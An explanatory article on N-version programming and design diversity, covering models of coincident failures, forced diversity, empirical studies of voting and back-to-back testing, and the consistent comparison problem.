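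The two kinds of dependence are easier to separate when the same question can be asked many times. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) did this with Fermi questions, which ask for rough estimates of quantities. Averaging a team's 30 estimates worked almost exactly as well as it would if they were independent given the question, with a median difference of at most 0.005 orders of magnitude. Across questions, however, the average errors of two models had a correlation of 0.83, or about 0.65 by measures less sensitive to extreme values. Averaging is different from voting, but this is the pattern Eckhardt and Lee described, in which errors are strongly related over the whole set of questions even though no connection is detectable on a single question.

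### What the model assumes

The model assumes that versions fail independently on a given input, which depends on the versions being separate draws. *When does 'Diversity' in Development Reduce Common Failures?* (Salako and Strigini, 2013) examines what happens when they are not. Events during the project that reach both teams violate the assumption, for example when the manager sends both an answer to one team's question or tests both programs on the same cases. Shared schooling and textbooks do not violate it, because they give everyone in the population the same blind spots, which raises θ on the affected inputs but leaves the draws separate.

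Suppose there is an even chance that somebody asks about a tricky input and that both teams get the answer. With the answer, each team's program fails on that input with probability 0.1, and without it, with probability 0.3. The average is 0.2, so independence given the input predicts a joint failure with probability 0.04. The true figure is the average of 0.1² and 0.3², which is 0.05. This is the coin example again, with the manager's message as the condition. In general, for two teams A and B,

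P(both fail on x) = θ_A(x)θ_B(x) + Cov(θ_A(x), θ_B(x)),

where the covariance measures how far the events of the project raise and lower the two teams' difficulty on x together.

This kind of dependence is not always a reason to keep teams apart. If nobody ever answered the question, both programs would fail on the tricky input with probability 0.09, so the message makes joint failures rarer even though it makes the versions dependent. The covariance can even be negative, for instance if the manager requires the teams to choose different algorithms. Salako and Strigini concluded that perfect isolation is not necessarily the best case, though people had often assumed it was.

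The model also treats successive inputs as independent draws from a fixed usage distribution. Real control systems receive long runs of similar inputs, so their failures come in clusters. Clustering changes how many failures are likely during one flight, though not the probability of failure on a randomly chosen input. Eckhardt and Lee also assumed a perfect voter and, like Knight and Leveson, counted a vote without a majority as a system failure.

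All the probabilities in the model are averages over the population of versions, so any particular pair could still be two that never fail on the same input. An engineer who has to approve one system needs information about the particular versions in it, which the model doesn't provide. The engineer also can't work out θ for a new project without a large number of versions of the same program. Lee and Eckhardt found that a million inputs were enough to estimate average failure probabilities precisely for the 27 versions of 1986, but they expected considerably different estimates from another set of programmers.

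The variance result requires all the versions to come from one population. A manager can change that by making the teams use different methods. Each method then has its own difficulty function, and an input that is hard with one method may be easy with another.

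## Forced diversity: when different methods help

*Forced diversity* means making versions differ on purpose, for example by giving the teams different programming languages, algorithms or testing methods. In 1989 Littlewood and Miller extended Eckhardt and Lee's model to cover it.

### Two methods, two difficulty functions

Littlewood and Miller give each method its own population of possible programs. A version written with method A fails on input x with probability θ_A(x), and one written with method B fails with probability θ_B(x). If the two teams work separately, both versions fail on x with probability θ_A(x)θ_B(x). Averaging over the usage distribution gives

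P(both fail) = E[θ_A]E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The first term is the prediction under independence. The covariance is positive if inputs that are hard with one method tend to be hard with the other, and negative if they tend to be easy. When both teams use the same method, the covariance becomes the variance of θ, and the formula reduces to Eckhardt and Lee's.

Suppose there are only two equally likely inputs. Versions written with method A fail on the first input with probability 0.3 and on the second with probability 0.1. For method B, both probabilities are 0.2. For method C, they are 0.1 and 0.3.

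| Methods | Both fail on input 1 | Both fail on input 2 | Both fail on a random input | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and A | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.05 | +0.01 |
| A and B | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0 |
| A and C | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 | −0.01 |

With any of the three methods, a single version fails 20 percent of the time, so if failures were independent, any two versions would fail together with probability 0.04. A version from A and a version from C fail together less often than that because they tend to fail on different inputs. In the extreme case, where one method's versions fail only on input 1 and the other's only on input 2, the two versions never fail together, even if both are faulty.

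These figures apply to a system that fails only when both versions do, such as two programs that monitor a nuclear reactor and can each shut it down.

### What mixing methods guarantees

Mixing methods can help even if the covariance is positive. The square of a difference is never negative, so E[(θ_A − θ_B)²] ≥ 0. Expanding the square and rearranging gives

E[θ_Aθ_B] ≤ ½(E[θ_A²] + E[θ_B²]).

The left side is the probability that a mixed pair fails, and the right side is the average for the two kinds of same-method pair. So if a pair of A versions and a pair of B versions are equally reliable, a mixed pair is at least as reliable as either. A manager with no reason to prefer one same-method pair over the other should use both methods.

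The condition applies to pairs, so equally reliable single versions are not enough. Popov, Strigini and Romanovsky (1999) overstated the result in *Choosing Effective Methods for Design Diversity* when they wrote that a mixed pair is better on average than either same-method pair if both methods give the same average reliability. Littlewood and colleagues made a similar claim that is also too strong. Suppose A's versions fail on the two inputs with probabilities 0.25 and 0.15, and B's with probabilities 0.4 and 0. A single version from either method fails 20 percent of the time. But two A versions fail together 4.25 percent of the time, and an A version and a B version fail together 5 percent of the time, because B's failures are all on the input that is harder for A.

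The choice is more difficult when one method is clearly worse. In an example from Popov and colleagues, 70 percent of inputs belong to one class and 30 percent to another. Process A leaves a fault affecting the first class in 1 percent of versions and a fault affecting the second in 5 percent. Process B leaves these faults in 10 and 3 percent of versions. Two versions can fail together on a class only if both have a fault there, which has a probability no higher than the smaller of their two percentages for that class. The probability that both versions fail is therefore at most 0.022 for two A versions and 0.016 for a mixed pair, so Popov and colleagues prefer the mixed pair, although B is the worse process overall.

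These limits allow for the worst case, in which the faults in the two versions coincide as often as possible. If the versions are separate draws, the manager can multiply the percentages instead, which gives limits of 0.00082 for two A versions and 0.00115 for a mixed pair and reverses their order. Which pair looks better therefore depends on how much the manager trusts the teams' isolation.

With majority voting, mixing methods can make a system less reliable even if all the methods are equally good. Littlewood and Miller showed this for groups of three versions. Suppose only three rare inputs cause failures. Method A's versions always fail on inputs 1 and 2, B's on 2 and 3, and C's on 1 and 3. Two versions from different methods fail together on only one input, but a majority of A, B and C is wrong on all three inputs, while three A versions are wrong on only two.

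### Why nobody can count on a negative covariance

The model allows a negative covariance but gives no reason to expect one. If an engineer could show that the covariance was negative, the product of the two failure rates would be a safe upper limit on the joint failure rate. In 2001, Littlewood and colleagues saw no way to justify assuming a negative covariance for a real system.

Littlewood and Miller calculated the correlation from two sets of experimental data. It was positive for the 27 versions of 1986 and negative for an experiment in which Knight and Ammann had seeded programs with errors, but Littlewood and colleagues call the second case "rather a contrived one". Establishing the negative correlation took 13 programs from one method and 29 from the other, more than any ordinary project would have. In *A Diversity Model Based on Failure Distribution*, Chen and May (2014) raise the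 more basic problem that nobody can say which programs belong to the population that a real version supposedly comes from.

Engineers may know which mistakes a programming language encourages, but they usually do not know how often those mistakes cause failures in use, and the covariance depends on that. Combining several measures makes the effect even harder to predict. Knowing how much two languages differ and how much two testing methods differ is not enough to choose among the four combinations. Popov and colleagues also suggest that a second measure might add nothing if the first has already made the teams' problems as different as they can be.

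### Thousands of contest programs

The largest body of evidence comes from the UVa Online Judge, a website that Miguel Revilla started at the University of Valladolid. It publishes programming problems, accepts solutions from anyone and checks them automatically. Van der Meulen and Revilla (2005), in *The Effectiveness of Choice of Programming Language as a Diversity Seeking Decision*, compared solutions in C, C++ and Pascal to three of its problems:

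- "3n+1" asks for the longest sequence produced by a simple arithmetic rule from any starting number in a given range.
- "Factovisors" asks whether one number divides the factorial of another.
- "Prime Time" asks what percentage of the values of n² + n + 41 are prime for n in a given range.

More than 13,000 people had submitted solutions to the first problem alone. Van der Meulen and Revilla used only each programmer's first attempt and ran the programs on 2,500 inputs for each of the first two problems and 3,240 for the third. They took the most common set of outputs as correct.

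They wanted to know how the gain from a second version changes as versions become more reliable. To simulate testing, they removed the worst programs from each language's pool until the average failure rate fell to a chosen level. They then divided the failure rate of a single version by the rate at which a random pair failed together.

When single versions failed on more than about 3 percent of inputs, pairs failed almost independently, and the choice of language made no difference. As the failure rate of single versions dropped below about 1 percent, the reduction in failures from using a pair fell increasingly short of what independence predicts, and it leveled off at a factor of between 10 and 100. If versions that each fail on one input in 10,000 failed independently, using a pair would reduce the failure rate by a factor of 10,000.

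Eckhardt and Lee's model can explain this pattern. Very bad programs fail on most inputs, so they make all inputs look about equally difficult. Once these programs are removed, the remaining failures are concentrated on fewer inputs. In his doctoral thesis, *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity*, van der Meulen (2008) reports that 8,069 incorrect first attempts at "3n+1" behaved in 1,012 different ways. Only a few of these behaviors were common, and a few mistakes largely determined which inputs were difficult.

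Part of the gain comes from the correct programs in the pools, not from faulty programs failing on different inputs. If one program in 50 is faulty and all the faulty ones fail on exactly the same inputs, a random pair still fails 50 times less often than a single program, because the second program is usually correct.

Pairing Pascal with C or C++ generally worked at least as well as any other combination, and often better. Van der Meulen and Revilla found one clear reason in the "3n+1" programs. To repeat a step for every number from m to n, a Pascal programmer writes little more than the two limits and rarely gets it wrong. A C or C++ programmer also has to write the test that ends the loop and the instruction that increases the counter, and people made many different mistakes in these parts. C and C++ share this notation, so pairing them with each other doesn't protect against such mistakes.

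In "Factovisors", the gain from pairing Pascal with C or C++ grew toward infinity at the lowest failure rates. The faulty Pascal programs that remained at those rates failed on different inputs from the remaining faulty C and C++ programs, so the pairs failed together less often than independent programs would. However, only 71 programmers had used Pascal for this problem. Of their first attempts, 42 were correct and 9 failed on every input, so only 20 could show a difference. Van der Meulen and Revilla warned that the result might be an artifact of how they removed programs, though they noted that ordinary debugging could have a similar effect.

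Van der Meulen later extended the work to more than sixty problems. A second version reduced failures about a hundredfold on average when the programs were reliable, but the additional gain from using a different language was "not very high".

It is uncertain how far these results apply to other software. The problems are small and mostly mathematical, the typical programmer was about 22, and programmers may have copied correct solutions from one another. Van der Meulen and Revilla therefore relied on relative trends instead of absolute failure rates. Chen and May thought the programs were too simple, and the versions far too numerous, to represent realistic practice.

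*An Empirical Study of the Effectiveness of 'Forcing Diversity'* (Popov, Stankovic and Strigini, 2012) tested combinations of several forced differences in a large population of programs. Some combinations reduced joint failures much more than leaving diversity to chance. But the gains varied greatly with the measures and the problem, and the results did not support a simple rule such as "the more diversity the better".

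### What two projects should share

Using different methods is one way to force diversity. Another is to change which events the two projects share. Salako and Strigini worked out when such a change reduces joint failures on average.

Suppose two versions contain the same fault, and a randomly generated set of tests has an even chance of exposing it. If both versions are tested with the same set, the fault survives in both with probability 1/2. If each gets its own set, that probability falls to 1/4, although each version is just as likely as before to keep the fault. Salako and Strigini proved more generally that, for teams that work in the same way, replacing a shared random event with two separate ones of the same kind never makes joint failures more likely on average.

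Knight and Leveson had used separate acceptance tests to avoid removing coincident failures before their experiment, which looks like the opposite reason. The two arguments are compatible because Knight and Leveson had many versions. If four versions share the fault, the probability that at least two of them keep it is 11/16 with separate tests and 1/2 with a common set.

The theorem applies only if everything else stays the same. For example, canceling a set of tests used on both programs would remove a shared event, but it would also make both programs worse.

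If the teams use different methods, separating the teams is sure to help only when the shared event affects both in the same direction. For instance, a client who brings the deadline forward probably makes every input harder for both teams. The manager could avoid this by buying one of the versions ready-made, but that program would differ in other ways too, and the theorem might no longer apply. If an event makes an input harder for one team and easier for the other, it is better to keep the event shared. A rule that the teams must use different algorithms might have this effect.

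Isolation also has drawbacks. Boeing decided against diverse software for its 777 airliner because diversity would have restricted the communication between software and system engineers that helps catch mistakes in the requirements. Salako and Strigini replied that a project can choose a compromise between complete isolation and no diversity, but their theorems can't identify the best one. For some pairs of options, the theorems show which is better but not by how much, and they apply only to systems in which one correct version is enough.

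### Different processes, different programs, different failures

Two versions can differ in how people developed them, in their program text, and in the inputs on which they fail. Only the last directly determines how often they fail together. Forced diversity varies the development process in the hope that different methods will produce different programs, which will then fail on different inputs. Littlewood and colleagues describe this as the informal view of how diversity works, but neither step is guaranteed.

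Different processes can produce much the same program, as Knight and Leveson argued about the six-language UCLA study. Even when the programs differ, they can fail on the same inputs, as unrelated faults caused them to do in 1986. Program text is an especially poor guide to whether programs will fail together, because programs in different languages always look different.

Researchers at City University in London and the University of Bristol looked for a link between faults and failures by inserting small mistakes into programs, such as replacing "<" with ">". According to van der Meulen, they could not confirm that programs with more varied faults failed on more varied inputs. The inserted mistakes were mostly slips, so these experiments provide little evidence about misunderstandings of the specification.

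The same doubt applies when two programs do the same job with different information. A reactor might have one program that monitors temperature and another that monitors pressure. This protects the reactor if all the temperature sensors fail for the same physical reason. But the two programs may still not fail independently, because the same situations may be hard for both teams to program for. Littlewood and colleagues therefore want separate evidence before anyone claims that such programs rarely fail together.

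Comparing the sets of inputs on which the versions fail would give the most direct evidence. If two sets have no input in common, the versions never fail together, however often each input occurs in use. In 1999, Popov and colleagues proposed experiments to measure how often different methods produce overlapping sets. These experiments would not need realistic test inputs. They thought this could work for individual procedures, but a separate study would be needed to find out whether the results carry over to whole systems.

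## How much voting still gains when failures are correlated

Voting may still be worthwhile when failures are correlated, because versions may fail together much less often than a single version fails. To find out, one has to compare the failure rate of a voting system with that of a single version.

Knight and Leveson reported in their 1990 reply that, on average, a single version failed on 0.0007 of the inputs and a majority of three failed on 0.00004. Voting therefore reduced the failure rate by a factor of about 18.

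The counts they published in 1986 give more exact figures. There are 2,925 ways to choose three versions out of 27. If exactly two versions fail on an input, 25 of these groups contain both and lose their majority. If three versions fail, 73 groups do, and if eight fail, 588 groups do. Adding up the lost majorities over all 1,255 coincident failures and dividing by 2,925 gives about 37 per group. Multiplying the versions' separate failure rates, as independence would allow, gives about 1. The same method works for groups of five:

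| System | Failures per million inputs, observed | Failures per million inputs, if independent | Observed gain over one version | Gain if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One version | 702 | 702 | | |
| Majority of three | 37 | 1.1 | 19 times | 640 times |
| Majority of five | 9.6 | 0.0016 | 73 times | 450,000 times |

A majority of three was 19 times as reliable as a single version, but it failed 34 times as often as predicted by assuming independent failures. With five versions, the gain was larger, but the prediction was wrong by a factor of about 6,000.

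More versions would have helped further. No input made more than eight of the 27 versions fail, so any 17 of them would have had a correct majority on all one million inputs, though few projects could pay for 17 programs.

### What the average hides

Much of the 19-fold gain came from outvoting one bad program. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, recalculated the figures without version 22, which failed on 9,656 inputs. The average single version then fails on 354 inputs in a million and the average majority of three on 32, an 11-fold gain. Their figures also imply that groups of three that include version 22 fail on average on only about 77 inputs in a million.

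In their 2001 survey, Littlewood and colleagues describe diversity as insurance against the risk that a single program turns out unusually bad. In their hypothetical example, adding a second version only halves the average failure probability, from 0.001 to 0.0005, but lowers the upper bound that an engineer can put on the failure probability with 99 percent confidence from 0.01 to 0.001. This could happen if the good versions all share a few faults and the worse ones have additional faults that affect different inputs.

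Anyone who happened to have a good version would have gained nothing from voting. Eight of the 27 versions failed on four inputs or fewer, so each was more reliable than the average three-version majority. Versions 8 and 20 failed together on 323 inputs. If they voted with one of the six versions that never failed, they would outvote it on all 323, and the system would be no better than version 8 alone.

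### Three ordinary versions or one good one

Three versions also cost more than one, so a fair comparison would spend the same money on improving a single program. Hatton (1997), in *N-version design versus one good version*, concluded that several versions are significantly more reliable than even the best single programs of the time, and cost-effective in the long run, especially where failures are expensive.

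He compares how much voting reduces the failure rate of ordinary programs with how much more reliable a state-of-the-art program is than an ordinary one. If voting reduces failures 19-fold, as it did on average in the 1986 data, a single program must be 19 times as reliable as an ordinary one to match three ordinary ones that vote. If three versions cost three times as much as one, the single program's failure rate would have to fall almost as fast as the cube of spending rises.

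It may not fall that fast, because the faults that cause frequent failures tend to be found first in debugging. The remaining faults are harder to find, and removing each one helps less. Littlewood and colleagues cite a study of large IBM systems in which a third of the faults discovered would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years.

Three versions may not cost exactly three times as much as one. The project needs only one set of requirements, and testers can compare the programs with one another, but the requirements need more care and the teams need coordination. In one experiment with professional programmers, a second version prevented about 70 percent of the failures that the first would have caused. The two together cost perhaps twice as much as the first alone, or less, because the second version did not need all the functions of the first.

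Others have reached the opposite conclusion. In *N-Version Programming... For the nth Time* (2009), Pike reports that Lui Sha compared spending a limited budget on several versions with spending it on one reliable implementation in 2001, and almost always preferred the single implementation. Pike agrees that N-version programming improves reliability but thinks correlated faults reduce the improvement too much for the technique to compete with other kinds of fault tolerance.

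The disagreement is largely about how much more reliable a single program becomes when a project spends more on it, which the experiments with many versions did not measure. The answer also depends on what another version costs.

### Whether the gain lasts as programs improve

Hatton also expected the advantage of using several versions to grow as reliability targets became stricter. If failures were independent, halving each version's failure rate would double the gain from majority voting among three versions. He accepted that real versions do not fail independently, but assumed the gain would still grow, only more slowly.

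Littlewood and colleagues checked this assumption against two sets of data. With the 27 versions from 1986, they imitated a better development process by removing the worst versions one at a time:

| Worst versions removed | Failures per million, one version | Failures per million, majority of three | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 698 | 37 | 19 |
| 1 | 354 | 32 | 11 |
| 4 | 191 | 26 | 7 |
| 8 | 83 | 4.7 | 18 |
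| 12 | 31 | 1.3 | 25 |
| 15 | 17 | 0.18 | 92 |

(Their average for all 27 versions is slightly lower than the 702 that the published counts give.)

They read these figures as support for Hatton, though the gain falls at first and then rises unevenly. Removing the best versions to imitate a worse process mostly reduced the gain, from 15 to about 8.

As with the contest programs, part of the increase comes from correct versions, here the six that never failed. After 15 versions are removed, these six are half of the remaining 12. Half of the possible groups of three then contain at least two of the six, so their majority vote is always correct. The increase therefore doesn't show that better but still faulty programs fail together less often.

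The NASA data showed the opposite trend. The researchers ran the same 20 programs in six conditions with different simulated sensor failures. In the three conditions where single versions failed least, on fewer than 100 inputs in a million, a majority of three was 2 to 5 times better than a single version. In the two where they failed most, it was 64 and 12 times better. Because the programs were the same throughout, this trend shows how the gain varied with the difficulty of the conditions, not the quality of the programs.

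Littlewood and colleagues accepted that neither experiment was designed to answer this question. In their preliminary model, the dependence between versions could rise or fall as the versions improved, and they saw no reliable way to predict which would happen. They concluded that one cannot trust the claim that diversity is always more cost-effective than a single version. The contest programs that van der Meulen and Revilla studied fit neither trend exactly, because the gain from a second version leveled off between 10 and 100.

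Hatton's more modest claim, that several ordinary programs can be better than one good one, holds despite this criticism. His expectation that the advantage will keep growing has much weaker support.

### Voting compared with testing

Some of the early interest in voting came from the hope that it would save on testing. In a 1984 paper that Knight and Leveson quote, Avizienis and Kelly suggested building reliable systems from versions that had not undergone verification and validation testing. They wrote that this might "decrease cost while increasing reliability".

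Kelly's 18 programs from UCLA failed on 27 percent of their test cases on average, and majorities of three failed on 20 percent. Even if three programs with that failure rate failed independently, their majority would be wrong about 18 percent of the time. Voting therefore helps little when programs fail this often, whether or not their failures are correlated. The 19-fold gain of 1986 came from programs that their authors had already tested.

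According to Knight and Leveson, only one of the university experiments had compared N-version programming with other ways to spend the money. Shimeall and Leveson (1991), in *An empirical comparison of software fault tolerance and fault elimination*, applied five techniques to a set of eight versions:

- Voting among the versions.
- Run-time assertions, which are checks that programmers put in the code to detect errors while the program runs.
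- Functional testing, based on what the program should do, with additional structural tests based on how its code is organized.
- Code reading by stepwise abstraction, in which a reader works out what small pieces of uncommented code do and builds up a description of the whole program.
- Static data-flow analysis, which traces how a program sets and uses its variables without running it.

The related thesis, *An experiment in software fault elimination and fault tolerance*, concluded that voting is not a substitute for testing, because voting on untested programs might not improve the chance of a correct result enough for systems where reliability matters. It also found that most of the faults were detected by only one technique, so a project that relies on one technique is likely to miss many faults that another would find.

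This is a reason to combine techniques, but their benefits may not multiply. In the same eight versions, extensive testing tended to miss the faults that caused correlated failures, which are also the failures voting handles worst. If testing mostly removes faults that the other versions would have outvoted anyway, it improves a voting system less than it would improve a single program. The experiment covered only one problem, so it is uncertain how often this happens elsewhere.

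### Why nobody can demonstrate very low failure rates

For a modest reliability target, engineers can test the whole voting system as if it were one program, without knowing whether its component programs fail independently. If the system fails on a fraction p of inputs, the chance that it passes n random tests is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 1 percent when n is about 4.6/p. Littlewood and colleagues therefore calculate that about 4,600 tests without a failure give 99 percent confidence that a system fails on no more than one input in 1,000. For one in 10,000, it takes about 46,000 tests. The protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in England went through a test of this kind.

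Butler and Finelli showed why the method is impractical for systems such as flight controls. Suppose a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, which means its average time to failure is ten billion hours. Testers running one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years for a failure, and with 10,000 copies running at once they would still wait 114 years. A single failure would also give only a very rough estimate of the failure rate.

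Engineers could instead extrapolate from debugging, using the fall in the failure rate as they remove faults to predict when it will be low enough. Butler and Finelli tried this with six programs from Nagel and Skrivan's study. The first program initially failed on 98 percent of inputs, and on 0.08 percent after five corrections. If the trend continued, the program would reach one failure per billion hours after 17 corrections, assuming it processed only one input a minute. But finding the last of those 17 faults would take about 22 billion tests, or 42 years at 1,000 times normal speed. For the other five programs, the figure ranged from 19 to 66 years. Testing programs that process inputs at more typical rates would take far longer.

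If versions failed independently, testers could calculate a voting system's failure rate from the rates of its versions instead of measuring it directly. Suppose three versions each fail on one input in a million and process one input a second. Testers could check each version's failure rate with 99 percent confidence in about eight weeks. Assuming independence, a majority would be wrong on about 3 inputs in a trillion, or roughly once in 100 million hours. Testing the voting system directly with the same confidence would take nearly 50,000 years.

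The saving comes entirely from assuming independence. Butler and Finelli calculate that without this assumption, the chance of a system failure in an hour could be anywhere from zero to about 1 percent. (The upper limit is about half that, since two versions must fail before the majority is lost.) The test results for the individual versions are consistent with every value in this range.

Testers also cannot check beforehand that the versions fail independently. The system loses its majority whenever any two of the three versions fail together, so no pair can fail together more often than the whole system fails. For the system to fail less than once in a billion hours, every pair must also fail together less often than that, and confirming this would take as long as testing the system itself.

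A system may still be this reliable even if nobody can show it beforehand. Littlewood and colleagues cite a tentative analysis of US aviation records that put failure rates for some avionics software between one per million and one per 100 million hours. They also knew of no catastrophic failure attributed to software design faults in a system with diverse versions. They considered this only weak evidence for diversity, because nobody knows how single programs developed with the same effort would have performed. Disagreements between versions in service are also hard to interpret, since either a brief hardware fault or a mistake in its program can make a version lose a vote.

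## Testing programs by comparing their outputs: missed faults and false alarms

Disagreements between versions are easier to investigate on a test bench than in a flying aircraft, and a second version can be useful for testing even if it never goes into service. In back-to-back testing, agreement between the versions counts as a pass, so a computer can generate and run the tests, and people only have to investigate when the outputs differ.

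Testers who compare the versions' outputs miss a failure if the versions agree on a wrong output, and get a false alarm if two correct versions give different outputs.

### Early projects that relied on agreement

Susan Brilliant and Knight collected several early examples in a 1987 preliminary report. The reactor manufacturer Babcock and Wilcox and the University of California, Berkeley, each wrote a version of a reactor protection program. If the two results agreed within a set threshold, the testers assumed they were correct. Otherwise, they checked both programs against the requirements. In a German reactor project, Gmeiner and Voges compared versions after finishing all their other checks and found 18 more errors, about 14 percent of all the errors they detected.

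The developers of the Airbus A310's slat and flap system did not test modules separately, arguing that the two versions "each provide for the other the most stringent test environments". Engineers at Sperry, by contrast, worried that both versions of their automatic landing system might contain the same fault, so they made comparison only one part of their testing.

These projects showed that comparison finds real faults, including some that other methods miss, but they could not measure how many it misses itself. Knight and Leveson had raised this objection to two of the reactor projects. Brilliant and Knight added that where comparison was the only test, there was no record of the faults it had missed, and where it followed other tests, nobody could tell whether it would have found the faults already removed.

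### How long a fault can stay hidden

After the coincident failures of 1986, Brilliant and Knight first thought back-to-back testing would be dangerous for critical software, but they became more optimistic after looking at the individual faults. Two faults very rarely caused identical failures on exactly the same inputs. Much more often, they produced the same wrong output on some inputs, but each also caused failures separately on others, which is enough to expose it.

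To measure the effect, they defined a fault's *overlap ratio*, r. Suppose a fault makes version 1 fail with probability p. On a fraction r of those failures, version 2 gives the same wrong output, and the testers see nothing. With an oracle, they would need 1/p tests on average to find the fault. With comparison, only the remaining failures are visible, so in the worst case they need

1/((1 − r)p).

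The worst case assumes that version 2's fault never shows up separately. If it does, the testers may correct version 2 first, and from then on every failure of version 1 is visible. Suppose each fault shows up separately with probability (1 − r)p. The first disagreement then takes 1/(2(1 − r)p) tests on average. Half the time it exposes version 2's fault, and finding the one in version 1 takes another 1/p tests. The average is

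1/(2(1 − r)p) + 1/(2p) = (2 − r)/(2(1 − r)p).

| Overlap ratio r | Tests needed, relative to an oracle, if both faults show up equally often | Tests needed in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.2 times | 1.3 times |
| 0.5 | 1.5 times | 2 times |
| 0.9 | 5.5 times | 10 times |
| 0.98 | 25.5 times | 50 times |
| 1 | never found | never found |

Testing with an oracle takes about 3 million tests to have a 95 percent chance of finding a fault that causes one failure in a million inputs. In the worst case, comparison takes 6 million tests at an overlap ratio of 0.5 and 150 million at 0.98. Brilliant and Knight concluded that comparison is almost as good as an oracle unless the ratio is very close to one. The extra tests take only computer time, whereas an oracle often requires people to calculate outputs by hand.

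The straight-line mistake of 1986 caused 231 failures in one version and made another fail on 37 of the same inputs. In the worst case, the two versions gave identical wrong outputs on all 37. They would still disagree on the other 194, so testers would find the first version's fault after about 5,200 tests on average. After they corrected it, finding the second version's fault would take another 27,000 tests. Testing against an oracle would have found that second fault in 27,000 tests from the start, so the overlap delays its discovery by only about a fifth.

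Versions A and D of the leap-year program both treat every century year as a leap year, so they agree on every input, and no number of tests comparing them will reveal the mistake.

Brilliant, Knight and Ammann (1990), in *On the performance of software testing using multiple versions*, returned to the subject three years later.

### What remains when every disagreement is fixed

Suppose two versions each fail separately on 50 inputs in a million. Both also contain a fault like the one in A and D, which makes them give the same wrong output on another 5. Testers compare the versions and fix faults until no disagreements remain. Each version's failure rate falls from 55 in a million to 5, but the two versions now fail only together and still agree on a wrong output as often as before.

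The testing has made each program 11 times as reliable, which helps anyone who wants to use one of them alone. For a system that compares the two in service, it has prevented many stoppages but none of the undetected failures. The same applies to voting, because the testing does not find faults that all the versions share, and a vote cannot correct them.

Saglietti and Ehrenberger had tried to estimate the reliability of systems tested back-to-back. They assumed that two versions are less likely to fail identically than to disagree. Brilliant and Knight accepted this for the start of testing, when the example has 100 disagreements and 5 identical failures per million inputs. By the end, the disagreements are gone but the 5 identical failures remain. Bishop's analysis left open whether ordinary testing raises the proportion of shared faults, but back-to-back testing should raise it, because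 only disagreements prompt corrections.

### A trial on the NASA programs

Mladen Vouk and his colleagues measured how often programs agree on a wrong output, which can mislead testers. Their study, included in *Experiments in fault tolerant software reliability*, used the 20 NASA programs at an early stage, when many still failed often. They formed four groups of programs that differed in failure rate and in how correlated the failures were, ran them on 200 random inputs, and checked the outputs against a reference program. The table gives the percentage of tests on which all the programs being compared were wrong but agreed with one another, averaged over every possible choice of programs from the group.

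| Programs in the group | One program wrong | Two wrong and agreeing | Three wrong and agreeing | Four wrong and agreeing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 18.5% | 4.4% | 0.6% | 0 |
| 6 | 37.9% | 3.0% | 0.3% | 0.03% |
| 9 | 36.6% | 5.4% | 1.4% | 0.4% |
| 13 | 44.3% | 9.2% | 2.0% | 0.5% |

Correlation between failures mattered more here than the quality of the individual programs. The programs in the group of four were individually the most reliable, but pairs of them agreed on wrong outputs more often than pairs from the group of six. When both programs in a pair failed, they gave the same wrong output 65 percent of the time in the group of four and 21 percent in the group of six.

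Numerical tolerances caused many further misses. The researchers treated two real numbers as equal if they differed by no more than 0.0001. Suppose the correct value is 1, one program outputs 1.00008 and another outputs 1.00012. Only the second is wrong by this standard, but the two outputs agree, so the comparison passes both. If a miss is any test on which the programs agreed and at least one was wrong, pairs from the group of four missed failures on 16.6 percent of tests. That is hardly better than the 18.5 percent for running one program unchecked. In about three quarters of these misses, only one of the two programs was wrong. Some of the errors may have been too small to matter in navigation, but the count doesn't separate those from the rest.

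Comparing more programs helps least with the most widely shared faults. *Experiments in fault tolerant software reliability* reports similar faults in as many as 14 of its 20 programs. If 14 programs share a fault, two programs chosen at random would both contain it 48 percent of the time, three would all contain it 32 percent of the time, and five 13 percent. If only two of the 20 share a fault, the chance that a random pair would both contain it is 1 in 190, and adding a third program to the comparison would expose the fault whenever it caused a failure.

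### Checks inside the program

Self-checks are an alternative to comparing outputs. A programmer adds statements that test whether the program's values make sense as it runs, such as checking that a calculated distance is not negative. Leveson, Cha and colleagues (1990) compared the two methods in *The Use of Self Checks and Voting in Software Error Detection*. They asked 24 programmers to write checks from the specification alone, then to read an existing program's code and add checks to it.

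The self-checks exposed faults that had escaped a vote among 28 versions on a million random inputs. Leveson and colleagues attributed this to the ability of self-checks to examine intermediate values, while a vote uses only the final results. A wrong intermediate value often has no effect on the output, as in Bishop's error masking. All the versions then agree on the correct output, even though one contains a fault that could cause a failure on another input.

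However, self-checks were not a dependable replacement for comparison. The programmers differed greatly in their ability to write useful ones. Some put a promising check in the wrong place, and many of the checks reported errors that did not exist. Checks based only on the specification were generally less effective than specification-based and code-based checks used together.

Comparing intermediate values between versions would expose some of the same faults but leave programmers less freedom to choose different designs, as in the UCLA six-language study. Leveson and colleagues pointed out that if the internal states had to be identical, there would be no reason to write several versions.

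### Correct programs that disagree

False alarms can arise from ordinary arithmetic. Suppose a program must open a relief valve if three readings add up to more than 0.6, and the readings are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Computers store most decimal fractions only approximately. In standard double-precision arithmetic, a program that adds the readings from left to right gets 0.6000000000000001 and opens the valve. A program that adds 0.2 and 0.3 first gets 0.6 and keeps the valve shut. Both programmers followed the specification, and their sums agree to 15 digits, but their outputs are opposite.

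A tolerance on the outputs can't help, because the valve can only be open or shut. The programmers could instead put the tolerance into the comparison and open the valve only if the sum exceeds 0.6 by more than 0.001. Both programs would then keep it shut for these readings. But this in effect moves the limit to 0.601, and readings that add up to about 0.601 can make the programs disagree in the same way.

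No other rule would do better. Suppose a rule gave the same decision for any two numbers that differ by at most d. It would give the same decision for 0 and d, for d and 2d, and so on, and therefore for every number. Any rule that can give different decisions therefore has a point where the decision changes, and two programs can get values on either side of it, however close those values are. Rounding the values first only moves that point to halfway between two rounded values.

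*The consistent comparison problem in N-version software* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1989) showed that in any application where versions base decisions on comparisons of finite-precision results, nobody can guarantee that the versions will decide consistently. In service, a voter could therefore find no majority among three correct programs if their decisions led to different later calculations.

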